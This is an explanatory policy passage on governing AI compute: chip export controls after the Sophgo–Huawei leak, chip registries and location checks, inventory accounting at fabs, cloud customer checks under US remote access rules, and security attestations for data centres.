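In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyzes electronics, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC alerted the Commerce Department. It also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware maker Bitmain, after a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

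This was a very large leak. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design. On 15 January 2025 BIS released the foundry rule and a second rule that blacklisted 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025).

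The transistor attestation is the record most likely to have stopped Sophgo's order. The main die in Huawei's original Ascend 910 measured 456 square millimetres, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 91 million transistors per square millimetre. If Sophgo's die was about that size, it had around 41 billion transistors, which is below the old warning level of 50 billion but well above the new limit of 30 billion. In that case, neither TSMC nor a packager could have signed the attestation, and TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver the chips. BIS would then have received an application for a die the size of an AI chip from a Chinese designer.

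The vetting form wouldn't have applied, because it covers only authorised designers and a Chinese company can't be one, although its question about quantity is meant for orders like this one, for millions of large dies from a little-known firm. A stock count at TSMC would have found nothing either, because TSMC had made the wafers its customer ordered and delivered them to that customer. The deception concerned who the customer was buying for, and only records that identify customers or follow chips after the first sale could show that.

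### A global chip registry

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes an international registry of AI chips, with producers, sellers and resellers reporting each transfer. The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor chips from fabrication through packaging and sale until their installation in a declared data centre. It would halt production of AI chips at any plant where this monitoring wasn't possible.

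| Subject | What a fab reports to BIS now | What the proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Quantities sold to authorised designers | All AI chips made, including those in stock |
| Specifications | Product name, and model number if known | Performance and memory of each model |
| Sales | First buyer | Each later owner |
| Identity | Nothing for individual chips | A unique number for each chip |
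| New fabs | Nothing | Notice before production starts |
| Designs | The designer's status | Permission for each design |

Unique identifiers would be the easiest addition, since many chips already have them. A manufacturer can burn a number into a chip during testing by permanently blowing tiny fuses, and Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key that can be used to verify which individual chip it is. But no central record links each number to an owner. If Sophgo's dies had carried registered numbers, investigators could have traced Huawei's processor to an order in minutes, without comparing designs.

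An identifier doesn't reveal where a chip is, however, and can be read only when the chip is powered up. A registry would also depend on Sophgo, or whoever held the chips next, to report sales truthfully. But identifiers would make a false entry easier to check. An official could pick the identifiers of twenty chips that a company claims to have in its warehouse and ask to see those chips.

Requiring notice of new fabs would be more useful for setting a baseline than for finding the fabs, since leading-edge fabs are already hard to hide. A regulator that knows a plant's equipment and planned output before production starts can compare later reports with them. It can also settle the terms for visits while the plant is still under construction.

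Limiting fabs to authorised designs is the most ambitious idea. The foundry rule already does something similar for some countries, but approval goes to the designer, who can then order any chip. Approving each design would remove that freedom. It would also require regulators to assess performance from design files, which BIS has called difficult, and to repeat the assessment whenever an engineer corrects a mistake and sends the fab a new version. Approving companies, and reviewing designs only for customers with no track record, seems far more workable.

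A global registry would also face a diplomatic problem because it would rely on production records from Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims as its territory. Any treaty would need to let Taiwan take part in a way that China could accept.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, comes closest to a registry of any bill before Congress. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled AI chips have a location-checking mechanism before they are exported. Licensed exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorised place or user, or had been the target of tampering. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, and require exporters to supply that information.

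A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes no longer than that, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. Delays along the route can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so it would be hard to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Norway.

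These duties would fall mainly on Nvidia, AMD and other companies that sell finished chips. A foundry would only make the hardware its customers designed. The mechanism is meant to address the smuggling of genuine Nvidia chips. It wouldn't have helped with Sophgo, because the dies TSMC made for Sophgo were someone else's design and had no such feature.

Nvidia has strongly opposed mandatory backdoors and kill switches, arguing that they would give hackers a way in. A location check is less intrusive than either because it doesn't let anyone disable a chip. In December 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it had built optional software that could check a chip's location. The bill was still pending in December 2026, and its best chance of passing has been inclusion in the annual defence bill.

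### Balancing the books

A registry of production is only useful if someone can tell when the numbers are wrong. The standard method, which nuclear plants use for uranium and plutonium, is to check that everything that came in is either still there or has left for a known reason:

opening stock + production − shipments − scrap − closing stock = 0

Fabs can do this easily for wafers, which are large, expensive and few. It is harder for dies, because some dies on every wafer don't work. The share that work is called the yield, and nobody knows it exactly until the dies are tested.

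Suppose a packaging plant receives 1,000 wafers of H100s with 60 dies on each, so it records 60,000 dies. At a 70% yield, 42,000 work and 18,000 fail. The plant had 2,000 good dies in stock at the start and has 4,000 at the end, so if none are diverted, it ships 40,000. Now suppose the manager secretly sells 3,000 good dies and records them as failures.

| | Honest books | 3,000 dies diverted | Diverted, after counting the scrap |
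|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Production | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Shipments | 40,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Scrap | 18,000 | 21,000 | 18,000 |
| Closing stock | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Balance | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Apparent yield | 70% | 65% | 70% |

The false records balance. The only clue is that the yield has fallen to 65%, which an inspector would find suspicious only if they knew it should have been 70%.

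An inspector could only estimate how many dies should work. If each die independently had a 70% chance of working, the number of good dies out of 60,000 would typically vary by only about 110. Real yields vary more than this because defects cluster and wafers usually move through a fab in batches of 25. If the yield of a batch typically differs from the average by five percentage points, the average over 40 batches will vary by about 0.8 points, or about 470 dies. An inspector who investigated only gaps more than twice that size would miss a diversion of 900 dies.

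Even this assumes that the inspector knows the plant's true average. Yields on a new process can rise by many points in a year as engineers fix the causes of defects, and can drop when something goes wrong. An inspector who knew only that the yield should be between 65% and 75% would have to accept the false books. The missing 3,000 H100s would be nearly four times the remote access threshold and almost 190 times the draft agreement's limit for an unmonitored cluster. The problem also grows with output, since five points of yield on 17,000 wafers is 51,000 dies.

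Tracking output over a longer period makes steady theft easier to distinguish from chance variation, because good and bad months partly cancel out while the stolen dies add up. A plant that processed 1,000 wafers and stole 600 dies a month would take 7,200 dies in a year, more than four times the typical chance variation over that period. But detecting this again requires a reliable figure for what the yield would be without theft.

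A better solution is to require the plant to keep its failed dies until an inspector has counted them. The inspector would then find 18,000 dies in the bins against 21,000 in the books, and would not need to know the yield to spot the gap. The manager could fill the gap with failed dies from another product, so the inspector would also want to test a sample and read any identifiers. Test equipment normally stores a map of which dies passed on each wafer, and the inspector could compare the bins with those maps too.

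"Scrap" is also less clearly defined than the equation implies. A full H100 die has 144 processing blocks and the main version of the chip uses 132 of them, so a die with a few faulty blocks is still a good H100. One with more faults might be sellable as a weaker model. A plant could honestly call a die scrap in March and sell it in June because demand had risen. Records for AI chips would need to list these partly working dies separately, or a plant could easily hide good dies among them.

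Even careful use of the equation won't reveal wafers that were never recorded. To find them, an inspector has to compare production with supplies from other companies. High-bandwidth memory is a promising check because each H100 needs five working stacks of it and few companies make it. Turning 3,000 stolen dies into finished H100s would take 15,000 stacks, and the memory makers' sales records could show where those stacks went.

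### Objections from industry

Companies' most serious objection to this kind of accounting is that yield is a trade secret. Yield largely determines what a working chip costs to make, so a rival foundry could use it to judge how far it lags, and a customer could use it to bargain. Leaving yield out of the reports wouldn't protect it, since anyone with the production and scrap figures can calculate it.

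Customers often know the yield of their own chips already, because a designer that buys whole wafers can count how many dies work. A foundry wants to protect its yield data across all customers and processes. A registry could protect this data by leaving the detailed records at the plant, where an inspector would check them and send the regulator only the final balance. The current rule covers quantities sold but not failures, so it doesn't expose yields, but it also can't detect the diversion in the example. Regulators will have to choose between protecting yields completely and checking the count. If the purpose is to account for AI chips, they should check the count and keep the detailed records on site.

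Critics also object to the foundry rule's reach beyond AI chips and to the work it creates. CSIS warned, in an analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, that most of the compliance work falls on fabs. The November changes also make some harmless chips harder to clear. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor made by TSMC, has 19 billion transistors, and a packager's attestation would have cleared it under the January 2025 rule. Because Xiaomi is Chinese, under the new rule a fab apparently has to presume that the chip is for data centres and cannot rebut that presumption without a licence.

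The Bureau of Industry and Security answered these complaints in advance when it issued the rule. It chose manufacturing process and transistor count because a fab or packager can verify them. It made fabs responsible for reporting because very few companies can make such chips, far fewer than design them. It also said that designers in Taiwan and partner countries, most of whom could proceed without a licence, account for the vast majority of fabs' revenue.

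That last point is true but has little bearing on small designers, who contribute little revenue and are the least likely to be on an approved list. According to 이, they were the main users of the packaging attestations. 이 expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers, six of which are among the 24 approved. Being on the list is now worth less to those six, because their signature no longer counts for some of the customers who needed it most.

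BIS has a reasonable case for accepting this drawback when the designer is Chinese. The Sophgo case showed how much a single false customer can obtain, and an exception for harmless-looking chips would encourage people to design chips to fit it. The case is weaker for an independent designer in Singapore or Brazil, which can avoid the presumption only with BIS's approval. How fairly the rule treats such companies will depend on how quickly officials handle their applications, and CSIS doubted in 2025 that BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule even before these applications added to its workload.

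## What a cloud provider would register and report

A cloud provider with only American and European customers has almost nothing to file under current US rules on AI chips. No federal agency keeps a register of large AI data centres, and no rule requires every provider to identify its customers. The remote access rule requires checks only to find customers with ties to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The 2024 proposals would have created a register and made customer checks routine.

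### Registering the site

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (September 2024) would have produced the first federal list of large American AI clusters. To register, operators would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October with their plans for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions. Operators would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing, and seven days to clarify an answer.

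Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and that in March a company ordered 60,000 H100s for delivery in August. It would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, more than two months before the chips arrived. The July and October notices would have covered the same cluster. If the company then bought nothing more, it would still have had to send BIS seven quarterly emails confirming this, the last in July 2027.

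Nearly all the topics BIS listed concern a company's own models, so the questions would have suited an AI developer better than a cloud provider that only rents out chips. The duty to report a cluster's location and total computing power came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the proposal cited. BIS could also ask about other matters under the proposal. Networking speed mattered only for deciding which machines formed a cluster. BIS did not propose to ask about electric power.

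It was also unclear whether the draft covered clusters that a company already owned. The executive order covered anyone who possesses a large cluster, but the draft's operative text refers to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. BIS's introduction suggests that it meant to include existing clusters. A final rule would have needed to say so, or the register would have started out missing many of them.

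President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. That law is still in force, so officials could probably revive the survey without asking Congress.

S.5616, the lapsed U.S. Senate bill, would have required less of operators, since its register would have held only locations and owners' names. But some operators would have struggled to tell whether they had to register. The bill defined a data centre as a set of machines in one place and required whoever "owns" it to register. Many data centres are colocation sites, where a landlord supplies the building and power and the tenants bring their own chips. If three tenants each keep 20,000 H100s in one building, the building is over the threshold at 8-bit precision, but no tenant owns enough machines to reach it and the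 landlord owns none.

Electric power would be useful to add to either register because officials could use it to check the other figures. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 13 megawatts for its servers, plus cooling. If a site reporting that many chips draws 40 megawatts, officials would have reason to doubt the count and ask the operator to explain the difference. The extra power might have an innocent use, such as several halls of ordinary servers, and newer chips do far more work per watt, so power figures can't replace a count of the chips.

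Under the draft international agreement, governments would also move their larger clusters to sites they declare to inspectors, so registration would be the first step in supervision.

### Europe's energy reports

The European Union already has something close to a register of data centres, built for environmental reasons. Operators must report by 15 May each year on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. They give its location, owner and operator, and its energy use, water use and data traffic.

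The European threshold of 500 kilowatts is enough power for roughly 400 H100s, less than a hundredth of the number that would have triggered the BIS proposal. The reports don't include who rents the machines or which AI chips a site contains, and their measure of server capacity suits general-purpose machines. The European Union publishes only aggregated figures. Still, a European government that wanted a register of AI clusters could start by asking the largest reporting sites about their chips.

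The United States would start from much less. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, received only nine responses to a pilot survey of 50 data centres. Operators regard their capacity and power use as commercial secrets, and they can easily ignore a request that carries no penalty. Under the Defense Production Act, refusing to answer can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the prison term would probably be the stronger deterrent.

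A complete register would need protection because it would show spies or saboteurs where the most valuable clusters are. The Act generally forbids officials to publish what companies tell them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, although companies would have sent the first notices by email.

### Identifying customers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to run a customer identification programme, a written procedure for finding out who each foreign customer is. The provider would have collected the customer's name, address, contact details and method of payment, the people who ultimately own or control it, and the IP addresses it used to log in. It would also have verified the customer's identity and kept the records for two years after the account closed.

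Each year the provider would have had to certify to the department that it had reviewed its identification programme and kept it up to date. It would also have been responsible for its foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy its services in bulk and sell them on. Each reseller would have needed its own identification programme, and the American provider would have had to drop any reseller that didn't follow it.

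A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had to file a separate report with the department within 15 days. The report would have included the customer's name, the training run's estimated size and dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. Biden's order used 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold.

This emphasis on hacking comes from the proposal's legal basis. Trump's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an executive order from the end of his first term, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented Biden's order as a further response to the same emergency. Trump later revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for reporting training runs, but he left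 the 2021 order in place, so the administration could still finish the identification part of the proposal under it.

S.5616 would have required customer checks to record at least the customer's name, internet address and ultimate owners, and where the customer would use the product. Providers and sellers would also have had to identify and report potential customers who might threaten national security. The bill set no minimum size for a cloud provider, so a small web-hosting company with one customer in Portugal would have had the same duties as Amazon. Its list of chips also covered a long-standing export category that includes specialised electronics with no particular connection to AI.

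But the bill left a large gap, because it required checks only on foreign persons and counted any company organised under American law as a US person. A Chinese company could have avoided the checks by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware and renting computing power through it.

California's SB 1047 instead based its checks on how much computing a customer rented. Operators of large clusters would have had to check any customer, American or foreign, that used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. They would have recorded the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assessed whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeated the check before each later use on that scale. They would have kept records for seven years for the state attorney general. They would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer rented, which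 neither federal proposal required.

| | January 2024 proposal | S.5616 | SB 1047 | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Cloud providers and chip sellers | Operators of large clusters | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
| Whom they look for | Foreign customers | Foreign customers | Anyone renting enough to train a covered model | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
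| What officials receive | Annual certifications, reports of large training runs | Reports on compliance and on risky customers | Records on request | Licence applications |
| Status | Never final | Lapsed | Vetoed | In force |

SB 1047's test best suits concerns about dangerous models, because it excludes the thousands of small accounts that could never train one and covers domestic as well as foreign customers. It would do little to limit China's access to computing, since a Chinese company could rent a useful amount while staying well below the threshold.

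### What the remote access rule requires

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud rentals, which the bureau had reaffirmed in 2014. The licence is still for the chips, not the rental. Chips that stay in the United States are never exported, and BIS describes the rule as covering "overseas data centers". A Chinese-owned company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence could therefore apparently rent them in Virginia without one. The January 2024 proposal would at least have required the Virginia provider to identify the customer.

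The duty depends on "knowledge", which has a broad meaning in export law. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A provider probably has knowledge if it notices a Chinese parent company's name on the invoices and asks no questions, but it may not if it checks properly and is deceived by a convincing forgery.

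BIS also expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore company, the provider should find out, though the stake alone may not make a licence necessary. It is harder to tell whether the licence requirement covers a joint venture split evenly between a Chinese and a Singaporean company, because the venture may have no obvious ultimate parent.

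A provider also has to consider its customers' customers, because access can be indirect. An independent Singapore company might rent the chips on behalf of a firm in Shenzhen, or it might run an AI model on them and sell the firm only the model's output. It is unclear whether the second case counts as indirect access to computing power, and the answer matters a great deal to companies that sell AI models over the internet.

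When an overseas data centre switches to serving covered customers after its chips arrive, the owner, operator or whoever makes the transfer needs the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original export, so buying the chips second-hand doesn't remove the requirement. Building them into a foreign server doesn't remove it either, because the rule drops the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

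BIS has also started to make customer checks a condition of chip export licences. Under its January 2026 policy on sales to China, the final recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips (Federal Register, 2026). A data centre in China that buys chips on these terms has a more explicit duty to check its customers than one in the United States.

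### A Singapore company with a Chinese parent

Suppose an American provider runs a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and in December 2026 a Singapore company asks to rent 1,000 H100s there for a year. The customer has a Singaporean address, director and bank account, but a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns it, and a firm in Hangzhou owns the holding company.

The Singapore address doesn't show who controls the customer, so the provider has to trace the customer's ownership up to Hangzhou. Singapore requires companies to report who controls them, but the register of that information isn't public. The provider would therefore ask the customer for an ownership chart and supporting documents, then check them against company filings, press reports and the source of the first payment.

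Once the provider finds the Chinese parent, it counts the chips. A thousand H100s exceed the rule's threshold by about a third. The provider also asks what the customer will run, and the customer says it will train a language model, so the exemption for recommender systems doesn't apply. The provider therefore needs a licence before service begins. BIS will consider the application case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial it applies to some exports but doesn't guarantee approval.

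| If the facts were different | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| The parent is in Tokyo | Check for resale to covered companies; no licence if there is none |
| The customer wants 700 H100s | Check whether other covered customers take the site over the threshold |
| The chips will run only a shopping site's recommendations | Record the basis for the exemption |
| The service began in October 2026 | Obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
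| The provider orders new chips for the contract | Make sure there is a licence before they ship |

For existing services, the provider must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it for a higher-level decision, so a provider that applied on 1 December could be waiting until the end of February, two weeks after the deadline. Some providers may also hesitate to describe old contracts to an agency that has just made disputed claims about whether such arrangements were lawful.

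BIS allowed the export of many of the chips behind these services under earlier rules. It can't easily take them back, but it can stop a provider that misses the deadline from getting more. That threat is serious for a company that expects to buy every new generation of Nvidia chips, but weaker for an operator content to run its existing machines until they wear out.

Sending chips to Malaysia normally requires a separate licence. The American provider is exempt if it files the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only the shipment to Malaysia, so the provider still needs a licence to serve the Hangzhou firm's subsidiary.

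### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a lot about a customer's work from its own equipment. It knows how many chips the customer rents, of what type and for how long. Its switches measure the traffic between machines, and its storage system records how much data the customer writes. Power meters show how heavily the machines are used, and account logs show when people sign in and from where.

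A provider can rule out a very large training run from the customer's bill alone. In 90 days, 1,000 H100s running at full speed at 8 bits could do at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold in that time would take at least 6,500 H100s, and about 32,500 at the more realistic pace of 40% of full speed at 16 bits. If the customer used fewer than 6,500, the provider needs to check nothing further. Between the two figures, it would have to look at how intensively the customer used the chips, or ask the customer.

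Patterns of activity can suggest what the customer is doing. In conventional training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, constantly exchange data and periodically save a large copy of the model. A service that answers users' questions is busier in the daytime, sends more data outside the data center and has less need for all its chips to exchange data with one another.

These signs are becoming less reliable because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and the attempts look a lot like ordinary use. A customer trying to mislead the provider could also add pointless calculations or alternate between training and real work.

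How much the provider sees depends on what it sells. If it runs the training software for the customer, it may know the size of the model. If it rents out whole machines, it usually sees only what passes through its own network and storage. A colocation provider may see little beyond how much power the customer uses. Some chips, including the H100, can encrypt data while working on it, so even an operator with full control of the building can't read it.

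A provider couldn't learn from these measurements what data went into a model, whether the model is dangerous, who will eventually use it, or what the same customer is doing at another provider. This makes the exemption for recommender systems hard to police. Training a recommender can keep chips just as busy as training a language model, and the provider can't look at the model to see which it is. The provider will have to rely on a signed statement from the customer, a contract that forbids other uses, and perhaps a right to send in an auditor if the activity doesn't match the statement.

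### Privacy, shell companies and foreign clouds

Customer checks would create large new files on people who have done nothing suspicious. The January 2024 proposal covered foreign customers of any size, including a student in Nairobi renting one small server for a few dollars a month. Providers would also have had to collect at least enough information from American customers to establish that they were American. Login records are especially sensitive because they can show where a journalist or dissident was working.

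A rule that applied only to customers renting hundreds of AI chips would mostly collect information about companies, because very few individuals rent that many. The 2024 proposal was broader because it was also meant to catch hackers, who often need only one cheap server. Providers could avoid its identification duty by persuading Commerce that they had a good programme for detecting abuse. That option is reasonable for hacking, which leaves traces, but it would be less useful against a forbidden training run, which may look exactly like a permitted one.

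Cloud providers have a good argument against reading customers' data, which may contain company secrets. A pharmaceutical company, for example, won't rent machines from a provider that might inspect its research. Without reading this data, providers can still report the facts most useful to a regulator, which are the customer's identity, the number of chips and the length of the rental. Providers already record two of these on their invoices.

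Shell companies are a harder problem. Anyone can set up a company in a few days, and a customer that intends to deceive will falsify its ownership chart along with everything else it submits. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan.

The money is harder to disguise. At $2 an hour for each chip, a common price in 2025, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year. A provider that asks where a six-month-old company with two employees and no products got that much money will catch the less careful schemes. A better-funded buyer could divide the order among ten companies that rent 100 chips each. The provider ought to notice if all ten came to it and wanted their machines on the same fast network. If each company used a different provider, no provider would see anything unusual, but training one model across all ten would be slow and awkward,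 though perhaps not impossible.

Only someone who sees all ten rentals could connect them. None of the American measures would let an official see all ten, because they require reports only about customers that are very large or that the provider already finds suspicious. If providers had to send a short notice of every rental above, say, 100 H100s, the regulator could connect the ten, but the government would also learn about many more ordinary businesses.

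American providers worry that they will lose customers to foreign clouds that don't require the paperwork. This was a strong argument against the January 2024 proposal, which applied to American companies and their resellers. A customer in Jakarta who didn't want to hand over ownership records could have gone to a French or Emirati competitor with the same Nvidia chips. The American provider would have lost the business, and the US government would have lost the information.

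The remote access rule largely addresses this by applying to the chips, so the French and Emirati providers need licences too. Enforcement will be harder, because BIS can't easily audit a data centre in a country that doesn't want it to. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats will matter most to governments that want American chips for themselves. Customers can still rent Chinese chips from a Chinese cloud, and that option will become more attractive as those chips improve.

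## Attesting to cyber and physical security

No general US rule requires AI data centres or chip factories to meet a security standard. The most detailed scheme so far is voluntary. Since October 2024, overseas data centres have been able to apply to receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they satisfy US officials about their security. The AI Diffusion Rule would have replaced that scheme's open-ended questions with a long list of fixed requirements, but BIS never enforced the rule.

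### What the statement has to contain

A security attestation is a signed statement that a site meets a security standard. If a Malaysian company running a Johor data centre with 10,000 H100s wrote only that "our facility is secure", the statement would be worthless because nobody could prove it false. A useful attestation would name a published list of controls (individual safeguards, such as requiring two proofs of identity to log in) and give the date the site met them.

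The attestation would also list the buildings, networks and staff it covers, and refer to evidence that an outsider could check, such as test results and guard logs. Someone with the authority to bind the company would sign it, because if a junior engineer signed, the directors could later say they knew nothing about it.

The penalty for a false attestation depends on who receives it. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. A false statement to BIS can also violate export control law, which punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Companies that sell to the government usually worry more about the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and gives whistle-blowers a share. That Act covers only claims for government money, so it wouldn't apply to a company in Johor with no federal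 customers.

The Justice Department used the Act in 2025 against MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor. In January 2021 the company reported a security score of 104 to the Defense Department, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It settled for $4.6 million, of which the whistle-blower received $851,000. The government's case concerned the false score and the missing safeguards, not a theft of data.

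### Who checks it

| | Self-attestation | Third-party audit | Government authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | The company's own staff | An accredited assessor, usually paid by the company | Officials |
| Example | A packager's transistor count under the foundry rule | The yearly audit in the Diffusion Rule | Validated end user status |
| Main weakness | The company marks its own work | The assessor wants to be hired again | Slow, and open to political change |

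Self-attestation works best for facts that are easy to check later, such as a chip's transistor count, which anyone can verify by opening the package and measuring the silicon. BIS guidance from May 2025 also used self-attestation for simple facts. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, exporters were to get a statement from the data centre that the buyer could operate there and that the site had the infrastructure to run the servers. They were to scrutinise sites of 10 megawatts or more more closely, which is enough to power nearly 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling. This helps expose a buyer whose "data centre" is a small office, but it doesn't show whether the site could keep out a thief.

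Cybersecurity is much harder to check afterwards, because a company can fix its settings the day before a visit and an intruder may leave no trace. That is a good reason to want an outside audit. Government authorisation adds access to intelligence about the company's owners and customers, which an auditor can't supply.

### The validated end user programme

BIS has run a validated end user programme since 2007, originally to speed up exports to trusted buyers in China and later India. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in any country to which AI chip exports need a licence, except countries under an arms embargo. The bureau expected only ten applications.

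The Johor company would have to tell BIS who its current and potential customers are and disclose any dealings with blacklisted organisations. It would describe its guards, access rules, network design and suppliers, and supply a security plan covering compliance with relevant standards from NIST, the US standards agency. It would also have to explain how much computing power each intended use needs. This could help BIS spot requests that look too large for their stated purpose, such as 10,000 H100s to run a customer-service chatbot for a regional bank.

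Malaysia's government would have to assure the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments would then decide whether to approve, and could attach conditions to its approval letter, such as a ban on access by people working for certain countries or a limit on the computing power supplied to them.

Once approved, the company would report to BIS by 15 July and 15 January each year. BIS specified that the reports list the chips in stock, when they arrived and who received them, how the site is using its computing power, and what each customer does with its share. The company must let officials inspect its records, including on site.

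The programme's best feature is that it treats everything in the application as a "continuing representation", so the company must promptly report any material change. A company that dismissed its night guards in March, for example, couldn't wait until the July report to disclose this, or excuse its silence by arguing that the application was true when it was signed.

The rule's weakness is that it sets almost no minimum standards. It requires a description of physical security but doesn't specify how many guards are enough. Officials can tailor the conditions to the risk, which is sensible for ten applicants, but an operator can't tell in advance whether it will pass, and two similar sites could get different terms.

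The committee can also revise or revoke an approval. In 2025 BIS announced that it was removing the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK Hynix from the China list, the older programme they had relied on to equip their factories. It did so because US policy had changed, not because they had failed a security audit. A data-centre operator could likewise spend heavily to qualify and then lose its approval when policy changes.

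### The terms in the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) split the data-centre programme in two. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could get universal status, which covered sites almost anywhere. Others could get national status separately for each country. Companies with either status had to meet the same long set of guidelines, Supplement No. 10.

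| Subject | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The applicant's own plan | US government's "FedRAMP High" controls, nine named controls and a yearly outside audit |
| Physical security | The applicant describes it | No windows in server areas; roving guards at all hours, or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | A personnel security plan | Vetting of anyone with unescorted access, and a programme to detect insider threats |
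| Suppliers | A plan to exclude prohibited vendors | No dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries |
| Chips | Inventory twice a year | Count for each facility twice a year, including lost, failed and resold chips |
| Customers | A list, with what each one uses | A list, from national-status companies only |
| On-site reviews | Yes | Yes |

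The new terms were stricter about security but required less information about customers. An American cloud provider with universal status would no longer have had to tell BIS who was renting its chips or why.

The proposed reporting requirements were also rather badly put together. The inventory was due on 15 January and 15 July, and the facility count on 1 February and 1 August, so an operator would have reported much the same chips twice within about two weeks. Listed companies would have had to report investments from arms-embargoed countries unless they were below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, so a company worth $10 billion would have had to report a stake as small as 0.01%.

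The personnel terms would have caused more trouble. An operator would have had to exclude anyone who had ever worked for the government or armed forces of an arms-embargoed country, or for a blacklisted company such as Huawei. People who had worked for any other company based in those countries would have needed extra vetting. The text set no time limit, so a technician in Johor who had spent a year at Huawei in 2012 could not have had an unescorted pass. These terms would have reduced the risk of a planted insider, but they would also have shrunk the pool of experienced staff in South-East Asia, where Huawei has been a large employer of network engineers.

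The most original proposed terms concerned model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Operators storing the most advanced weights would have to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. A connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could work only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. Spread over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, that gives a limit of 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than a home internet connection. At roughly four bytes per word fragment, the limit equals about 16,000 fragments a second, and a popular chatbot sends out much more than that. Since operators couldn't have slowed every connection to a safe speed, the rule would have required them to make sure that the fast connections carried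 only the chatbot's answers.

Operators also had to keep a chain of custody for chips in transit, report thefts within 30 days and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. It is hard to imagine how those procedures would work against a seizure by the host government. The main penalties for breaking the terms were loss of status and refusal of future chips.

### What survived the rescission

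*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's formal text, gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with the main cyber and personnel requirements. By then BIS had been saying for eight months that it wouldn't enforce any of the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General in November 2025 to determine whether the press release announcing this was itself a rule.

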